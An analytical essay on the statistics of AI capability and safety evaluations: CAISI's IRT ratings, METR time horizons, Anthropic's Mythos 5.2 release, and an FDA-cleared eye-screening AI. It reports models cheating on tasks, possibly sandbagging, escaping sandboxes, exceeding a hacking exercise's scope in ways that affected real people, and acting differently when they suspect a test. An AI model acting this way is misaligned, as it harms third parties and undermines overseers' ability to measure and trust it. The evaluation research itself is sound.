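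### How a rating becomes "about 8 months"

CAISI converts ratings to time by plotting each one against the model's release date and looking for the US model with a similar rating. For DeepSeek this was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI also fits a trend line to each country's leading models, and the lines are also roughly eight months apart.

CAISI gives no interval for the lag, but we can estimate how much uncertainty comes from errors in the ratings. We assume GPT-5 has the same rating and margin of error as DeepSeek. If GPT-5.5 marks the frontier at the time of DeepSeek's release, US models gained 460 points in eight months, or about 57 a month. At that pace, a 40-point error in the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5 changes the lag by about 0.7 months. The pace was slower from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, about 33 points a month, so the same error would change the lag by 1.2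 months. Sampling error alone therefore leaves the lag at roughly seven to nine months. The estimate also depends on when companies released their models, since a new model can only be matched to one that already exists.

The GLM-5.2 report adds a shaded band around each trend line. CAISI fits the line by least squares to "frontier" models, those with a higher rating than any earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1. The band is a *Working-Hotelling band*, which at date x extends above and below the line by

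√(2F) × s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x_i − x̄)²).

Here n is the number of frontier models, x_i are their release dates, x̄ is the average date and s is the typical distance of the models from the line. F is the 95% point of the F distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom. With ten models, √(2F) is about 3.0, while an interval for the line at a single date would use 2.3. The larger multiplier makes the band wide enough to cover the entire true line 95% of the time, if the trend is straight. With evenly spaced releases, the band is nearly twice as wide for the oldest and newest models as in the middle.

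The band shows where the trend line could plausibly be. To get an interval for a lag, one has to read the chart horizontally and add the error in the Chinese model's rating. In an invented example, the US line rises by 50 points a month, the band is ±60 points where the line reaches the Chinese model's rating, and that rating has a margin of ±30. The combined margin is √(60² + 30²) ≈ 67 points, or about 1.3 months. Even this would be slightly optimistic, because a model is more likely to count as frontier if luck has raised its rating, much as the best of many variants on Arena looks better than it is.

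CAISI's two evaluations are not comparable enough for GLM-5.2's six-month lag to show that China is catching up. The two Chinese models score within about 2 points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks where CAISI reports both. GLM-5.2 leads by 7 points on the eighth, a set of hacking challenges called CTF-Archive-Diamond, where DeepSeek's score is partly an estimate. Yet CAISI matched DeepSeek to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which was released four months after GPT-5. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped the abstract reasoning test, on which DeepSeek did badly, and added ExploitBench, a test of developing software exploits. Some of the difference in lag may come from this change.

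The lag also depends on the skill tested. In a separate IRT fit for cyber tasks, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The UK AI Security Institute also found the two models similar on short cyber tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. That range reflects the difference between two kinds of task, so more trials would not narrow it.

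### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the full passage, which bases the estimate on "standard reasoning benchmarks". On these, DeepSeek's model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI reads DeepSeek's data more favourably, as showing that the model matches Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *DeepSeek V4* says the lag "feels further" than 3 to 6 months.

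The disagreement is much larger than the error in the ratings, and it comes almost entirely from the choice of tests. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 20 points in the table of domain averages. Cyber accounts for 39% of that lead, abstract reasoning for 33%, and mathematics for only 2%. Three benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report (CTF-Archive-Diamond, the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 and a software test called PortBench) account for about 89% of the lead.

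CAISI replies that it committed to its suite beforehand and did not choose benchmarks based on results. This is a good defence against the charge that it picked tests DeepSeek happened to fail. DeepSeek's comparison lacks this protection, because a developer that knows its scores can choose which to publish. But CAISI's advance commitment does not make its suite representative of what users need, or justify giving one abstract reasoning test as much weight as three mathematics tests.

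Another advantage of CAISI's suite is that neither model is likely to have trained on the questions in PortBench, which is private, or in the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, which is not public. These tests also leave more room for scores to differ than the three mathematics tests, on which both models score at least 96%. However, a larger gap on the private tests does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public ones, because the private tests also measure different skills. DeepSeek's estimate will better match the experience of people who want a model for school-level mathematics or science questions, while CAISI's will better match that of people who want an agent to write software.

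Scores also depend on the evaluation settings. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The standard errors on those scores are mostly about 1 point. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench in that assessment but 24% in a report on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, published two weeks later (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

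### One ability for all skills

The published scores don't fit the assumption behind a single rating, that a model which is better at one kind of task is also better at the others. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above DeepSeek, but DeepSeek scored higher on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, a test of olympiad-level science problems. A buyer who followed the ratings would choose the wrong model for those tasks.

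The rating gap between two models depends on which domains are included. Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek by 7.7 points on the average of the five domains. Leaving out abstract reasoning reduces the lead to 5.3 points, and leaving out mathematics raises it to 10.3. Each point corresponds to about 26 rating points for this pair, so the rating gap would be roughly 140 without abstract reasoning and 270 without mathematics, compared with 199 for all five domains. This calculation is crude, because removing a domain would also change the scale, but the range is much wider than the ±39 implied by the published margins, which describe the error within the chosen mix of domains.

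The same problem affects a model with few results. UK AISI and CAISI rated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, and they note that the model's interval is wider as a result. The wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at developing exploits compared with other cyber work.

CAISI could also check whether any tasks favour US or Chinese models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an analysis of a safety benchmark, does a similar check by testing whether models from one developer pass an item more often than equally able models from another. With 35 models, CAISI's groups would be small.

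### Equal discrimination

The one-parameter model also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption:

log-odds of success = a_j(θ_i − δ_j)

The *discrimination* a_j measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a_j is 1, and 91% of the time if it is 2.3. An ambiguous question, which strong models often get wrong, has low discrimination.

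Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, compared the two-parameter model with the simpler model on 166 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The two-parameter model fitted clearly better, but the two models' ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995. Bulut concludes that the simpler model works nearly as well for ranking.

That is right for a leaderboard on which the best entry solves 79% of tasks and the worst 0.4%, but less accurate for close comparisons. Ability estimates with a correlation of 0.995 still differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The abilities in Bulut's data have a standard deviation of roughly 300 points on CAISI's scale, so the choice of statistical model typically moves a submission by about 30 points, which is as large as the 95% margin on DeepSeek's rating. A shift that size would not change the finding that GPT-5.5 is far ahead, but it could easily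 reverse the order of DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini.

Bulut's results do support CAISI's choice to run every model in the same agent software (scaffold). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, models' abilities estimated from other scaffolds correlated at 0.95 with their abilities in the benchmark's reference scaffold. Results from one scaffold are therefore a reasonable guide to how most models would compare in others.

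### Thirty-five test takers and more than a thousand tasks

Psychologists developed IRT for exams taken by thousands of people. CAISI had 35 models, and six of its current benchmarks alone contain 1,115 tasks. With so few models, the difficulty of any single task is very uncertain. Even if all 35 models had a 50% chance of solving it, which is the most informative case, the standard error of its difficulty would be 1/√(35 × 0.25) = 0.34 in log-odds. On CAISI's scale, that gives a 95% margin of ±115 points. A model's ability is much easier to estimate, because the estimate uses results from all the tasks the model attempted, and the errors in their difficulties partly cancel.

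The cancellation is not guaranteed. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four common ways of fitting IRT models, using simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test takers too few to recover item parameters well. CAISI had only 35, and the abilities of its mix of leading US and Chinese models may well form clusters instead of following a normal distribution.

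Other results are more reassuring. Bulut simulated leaderboards with 200 or 500 tasks and between about 27 and 54 submissions, and found that estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, and estimated difficulties 0.96. But Bulut generated the data from the same kind of one-parameter model that was then fitted, so the simulations show how well it works when its assumptions hold. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted difficulties from only 12 models and found that dropping any one of them barely changed the results, with average correlations of at least 0.97. This shows that no single model dominates the estimates, but they could still be inaccurate, since any two of the refitted versions share ten models.

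The evidence suggests that having few test takers is a bigger problem for individual tasks than for the ratings of models with complete results. The one-parameter model is a sensible choice because estimating a discrimination for every task from 35 results would add a lot of noise. The risk is greater where CAISI uses task difficulties to fill in missing results. DeepSeek attempted only some of the 285 tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, and CAISI used IRT to estimate that it would score 32% on the full set. CAISI gives no error margin for this estimate, although it is DeepSeek's only published score in the domain that contributes most to its gap with GPT-5.5.

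Following Jiang and colleagues' advice, CAISI could simulate results from its fitted model and check how well its method recovers the ratings. In May it promised a fuller account of its methodology "in the near future". The July assessment explained the trend bands, and the Kimi K3 report, which UK AISI and CAISI updated in August, refers readers to earlier reports for the method. Outsiders can't test the fit using CAISI's equations and benchmark totals. They would need each AI model's result on each task, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish. CAISI could publish these results for its private tests without revealing the questions.

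### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI computes a similar rating, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from benchmark scores collected from its own tests and from other sources. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the logistic function, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. This is a two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of tasks.

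| | CAISI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | results on individual tasks, from its own tests | total scores on benchmarks, from several sources |
| Discrimination | the same for every task | a separate slope for each benchmark |
| Weighting | equal for each domain in the DeepSeek evaluation | depends on each benchmark's estimated slope and noise |
| Interval | 95% confidence interval | 90% credible interval |

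The benchmarks' slopes differ enough that a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch can estimate these slopes because it has data on far more models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Outside sources also often test different models with different software.

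Epoch has since improved its error bars by switching to Bayesian credible intervals. The error bars in the 2025 paper showed how far a model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, which is not a confidence interval. The current index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no error by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

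Ho and colleagues also estimated that frontier models gained 0.55 units a year on their paper's original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that pace, a gap of 0.2 units, roughly the spread of the top ten models, corresponds to a lag of about 4.4 months. The 95% interval for the pace puts the lag between 3.6 and 5.3 months, assuming the size of the gap is known exactly.

A single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images, while Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Still, the predictions were good overall for benchmarks with many scores.

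The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, which is that the distances between ratings depend on the assumed logistic curve, and other curves can fit the scores equally well. The order of the models depends much less on the choice of curve. The objection applies to CAISI's claim of 14 times the odds and to any straight trend line through the ratings. It hardly affects the comparison of DeepSeek with GPT-5, because two models with about the same rating would remain close if the scale were stretched. Matching a new model to an older one with a similar rating is therefore a sounder way to measure a lag than comparing trend lines.

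### IRT on safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) applied IRT to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. In these benchmarks, a "correct" answer is usually a refusal of a harmful request, and "ability" is a tendency to behave as the benchmark rewards. Both of CAISI's simplifying assumptions failed on these data. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, and a single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models.

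Three factors, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the tests of harmful requests had correlations of about −0.7 with scores on a test that rewards answering harmless ones. An overall safety rating would partly cancel out these opposing results, so a cautious model and a permissive one could get the same score.

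With few models, the estimates of discrimination were unstable even in this large collection. The researchers split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately and selected the 25 most discriminating items in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench. Priors that pulled extreme values towards the average raised this to 68%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) had only 29 models, so the share of models that passed an item could take just 30 values.

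IRT can also reveal suspicious patterns in a model's answers. Failing easy items while passing hard ones is improbable, even if the model's total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to act with maximum caution on only some test items, as a model might if it recognised an evaluation. Their method caught at least 80% of these cases, using a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. A model that was more cautious on every item would not produce this pattern, so detecting its caution requires an earlier estimate of its ability.

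With this method, about ten items, each chosen based on the previous answers, were enough to estimate a model's full score on several of the benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. Such short tests are useful for tracking or comparing models, but they can't certify that failures are rare, because even ten safe answers to randomly chosen requests would only support an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

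## Release reports on frontier models: METR's time horizons and Claude Mythos 5.2

CAISI's ratings rank models but have no natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, instead measures capability in human working time. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR also tests some models shortly before release, and Anthropic publishes METR's conclusions in its *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models.

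### Fitting the curve

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks the length t is the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

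log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here h is the horizon, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length t doubles. When t equals h, the log-odds are 0 and the chance of success is 50%. The equation resembles those used in item response theory, except that METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, so it does not have to estimate difficulty from other models' results.

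Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6. It should complete 65% of 2-hour tasks and 35% of 8-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 48 minutes. It should also complete 10% of tasks that take about 50 hours. A buyer who needs reliable work should look at the 80% horizon. An evaluator worried about misuse also has to consider the long tasks, because an attacker can keep trying.

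A model with a 2-hour horizon is predicted to solve about half of 2-hour tasks, but its chance on any particular task may be far from even. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

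### The interval and its upper end

METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. It refits the curve to each new sample and gets an interval from the spread of the resulting horizons. This is a cluster bootstrap with task families as the clusters and two further levels of resampling.

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

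| Model | Horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | 2.1 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The upper end grows because the curve depends on the contrast between tasks a model solves and tasks it fails. When a model fails only a few tasks, some redrawn samples contain hardly any failures, and the curve fitted to them crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, which cut the upper end for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The ratio rose again with Opus 4.6, which came out within days. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above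 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

Suppose a developer required extra safeguards for any model unless its horizon was clearly below 40 hours. Opus 4.5 would pass, since the upper end of its interval is about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 would fail even though its estimate is about 12 hours, because the upper end of its interval is not below 40. To fix this, the developer would need more long tasks, preferably ones that the model fails, rather than repeated runs of the same tasks.

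METR's intervals are also a poor guide to whether two results on the same tasks differ, because they include the variation expected from drawing a new set of tasks. When METR moved its tests to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes (interval 49 to 171) to 78 minutes (39 to 150). Although these intervals largely overlap, a paired t-test on the task scores showed that o3 had done significantly better in the old software, as had GPT-4o. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can also run paired tests between models.

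### A pre-release report without an upper bound

An evaluator who wants to show that a model is not yet dangerous needs an upper bound on what it can do. METR had a useful upper bound for GPT-5 in August 2025. On the task set METR used then, the interval for the model's time horizon ended at 4.7 hours, far short of the weeks-long projects a model would have to complete to run AI research alone.

That bound was valid only if GPT-5 had done its best. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR further confidence that the results were not misleading. METR therefore based its judgment of risk on this evidence as well as the statistical bound.

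By June 2026, METR could no longer set an upper bound on the capabilities of every model it tested. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to give such a bound quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR reported that it could not bound the model's capabilities with these tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks.

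Three other kinds of evidence supported this conclusion. The results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, Anthropic shared a little supporting information, and Mythos 5 sometimes made mistakes, such as misreading nuanced instructions and choosing poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. The mistakes are the strongest of this evidence because such weaknesses would matter in real research. Consistency with the trend is much weaker evidence, since a model far above the trend could also have done well on all the available tasks. METR acknowledged that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

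METR then began to rely more on the developer. In September, METR (2026) explained that it had based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and had used its own tests as a supplement. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on one task that involved training a small language model quickly and on what Anthropic told it. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of these findings before METR approved the final version.

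### Longer tasks and the remaining doubts

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR's January data had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. At that pace, the interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 16 months of progress.

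The full title of the update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that software can check many coding and mathematics tasks automatically, while research also requires judgment. METR therefore asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model with a long time horizon on checkable tasks may be of little use for the parts of a researcher's job that depend on judgment.

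The human times are another source of error. In the January task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. Systematic error is a bigger problem, because an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. However, METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day.

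The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every log₂ h shifts by the same amount and the slope of the trend stays the same, but a proportional error that grows with task length changes the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger people, but would need more data from METR to test this.

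Release thresholds concern a model's level of capability, so the fixed factor still matters. With a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when models reach any given horizon by about five months, which is longer than the gap between some recent releases.

The choice of tasks may matter even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam's extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

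Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation, since Naam derives the 26.7 hours from another index, not from a METR measurement. But METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. In NIST's terms, METR's intervals describe performance on the population of tasks like METR's own, and a company's research tasks are a different population. The company's own tasks are therefore the better sample for judging whether AI can automate that research.

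### The sandbox results for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic also tested whether the model would break out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape in these controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). How much this improvement means depends on its size and the number of runs.

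In an invented example, a new model escapes in 3% of runs, and two older models escape in 3.2% and 40%. An evaluator would need about 20 independent runs per model for a roughly 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3% and 40%. The same chance of detecting the difference between 3% and 3.2% would take about 118,000 runs per model, so in any ordinary test the evaluator should treat the new model and the 3.2% model as tied.

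Neither comparison would show that a rate of 3% is acceptable. A controlled test is also a poor guide to how often a model would escape in normal use, where the barriers may differ and there are far more runs.

### What decided that the risk was low

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but its policy does not derive that rating from an interval. *Section 2*, a published summary of part of an earlier system card, describes how version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, moved away from fixed capability thresholds towards overall assessments of risk.

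Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses misalignment in eight numbered claims, graded in words. The third claim, for example, is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". It rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of the training actually used, and the alignment tests. Two of these lead to a verdict of "unlikely" and two to "somewhat unlikely".

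Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned before anyone looks at the evidence, and a misaligned model would look clean on each of four lines of evidence one time in three. If the lines are independent, looking clean on all four reduces the probability of misalignment to about 1%. If there is also a 10% chance that a misaligned model would look clean on all four for a single reason, the probability only falls to about 10%. Anthropic's analysis of its training process at least does not depend on the model's behaviour in tests, which makes a shared failure less likely.

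Individual incidents can change the rating. In the earlier system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one case, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

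The Wilson interval for that rate is very wide, from 11% to 35%, and applies only to reruns of the same exercise. But the exact rate hardly mattered, because nine occurrences in 43 runs are enough to weaken an argument that depends on that kind of behaviour being very rare.

Anthropic's test for automated AI research comes closer to a numerical threshold. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the pace of development that Anthropic could attribute to AI, and adds that external testing was consistent with this. However, METR (2026) wrote in its summary for the same card that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Test results can be consistent with Anthropic's finding without confirming it, just as a non-significant difference doesn't show that two systems are equal.

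Four days before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR published a deeper investigation of Anthropic. Its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

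A threshold of 2 lies inside this interval, so the answer depends on who bears the burden of proof:

| Rule for a threshold of 2 | Result for 1.9, interval 1.3 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Crossed only if the whole interval is above 2 | not crossed |
| Crossed if the best estimate is above 2 | not crossed, by 0.1 |
| Treated as crossed unless the whole interval is below 2 | crossed |

If the interval is a 95% interval and the uncertainty is symmetric on a log scale, the probability that the pace has at least doubled is about 40%. The probability that AI alone has doubled it is lower. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra 0.9, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.5.

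Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes this, and Cotra has also written that the threshold appears to have been crossed already. More data would help, but the two sides could agree on every number and still disagree about the threshold, because the policy doesn't state which of the three rules applies.

Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about biological risk. In an exercise with expert teams, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the threshold, but asks what number would have crossed it. Without a limit set in advance, evaluators cannot certify a model from even a precise estimate, and the decision rests on expert judgment.

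The other two leading developers also left the final decision to people in the 2025 versions of their frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described its capability thresholds in words. When automated tests indicated that a model might have reached one, an internal safety group weighed all the evidence and made a recommendation to the company's leadership. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set an alert level for test results that was meant to trigger before a model reached a critical capability. That buffer allows for progress between evaluations, but it protects against sampling error only if it is also wider than the test's error. Neither framework specified a confidence level for these decisions.

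### When the model suspects a test

All of these estimates assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in use, an assumption that is harder to defend for Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's audit of the model, investigators used tools that read its internal activity, and a judge model scored whether awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such an influence in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

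The possible effect on a measured failure rate is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, q_s its failure rate in those runs and q_u its failure rate in the others. Then

observed rate = a × q_s + (1 − a) × q_u.

If a model in real use does not suspect a test, the failure rate that matters for release is q_u, the rate in runs without suspicion. Suppose that a model fails in 3% of all test runs and suspects a test in 43% of runs, Anthropic's figure. Then q_u would be 0.03/0.57, or about 5.3%, if every failure came from the other 57% of runs, and zero if none did. The overall failure rate alone doesn't determine where q_u falls in that range. For a model that suspected a test in 90% of runs, the range would be 0 to 30%.

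The upper figures are worst cases, not forecasts. cheema objects that Anthropic estimates neither the size nor the direction of the effect. A model that believes nothing in a test is real might misbehave more often there than in use, which would make the observed rate too high. The range is as wide with 100,000 runs as with 500, because extra runs make the observed rate more precise but don't show how it divides between the two kinds of run.

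A clean test result is also weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. If it suspected a test in 90% of 300 clean runs, only 30 relevant runs remain, and the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. Even those 30 may not be representative, since something made them look less like tests.

Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Widening an interval to account for this would require an estimate of how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being evaluated.

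An evaluator could narrow the range by running the same scenarios in two versions, one more obviously a test than the other, and comparing the failure rates. Detecting a doubling from 3% to 6% with 80% power would take about 750 independent runs of each version, or fewer if pairing the scenarios reduces the noise. If the rates were close, the evaluator would still need an equivalence margin to claim that suspicion makes no important difference, and evidence that the model suspected one version less than the other.

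Evidence gathered outside of tests can also help. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before deployment as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring real use avoids the question of whether an artificial test is convincing, but it can detect failures only once the model is in use, so it cannot replace the evidence needed for the initial release.

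## A medical AI approved against a statistical target set in advance

Medical regulators routinely ask for a numerical limit, fixed in advance, that a system must beat, which the AI developers' policies lack. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

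### The trial

Diabetic retinopathy is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx developed software so that family doctors' offices could do the examination. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's test of the software on 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The software then reported that it had detected more than mild disease, that it had not, or that the images were too poor to use.

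Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same patients with a different camera. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's output, and their majority vote counted as the truth. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and held the results in escrow. IDx therefore couldn't adjust the system, look at early results or pick the best of several versions.

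The trial measured *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease that the software flags, and *specificity*, the share of patients without the disease that it clears. Of the 819 patients with both a reference grade and a usable result, 198 had the disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621.

| | Limit to rule out | Accuracy assumed in planning | Result | 95% interval |
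|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

(The raw shares are 87.4% and 89.5%. The published figures come from a logistic regression, which for specificity also adjusts for how the trial recruited patients.)

### Which target the software beat

Abràmoff and colleagues write in their abstract that the system exceeded "superiority endpoints" of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The estimated sensitivity was above its endpoint, but the confidence interval starts at 81.8%, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

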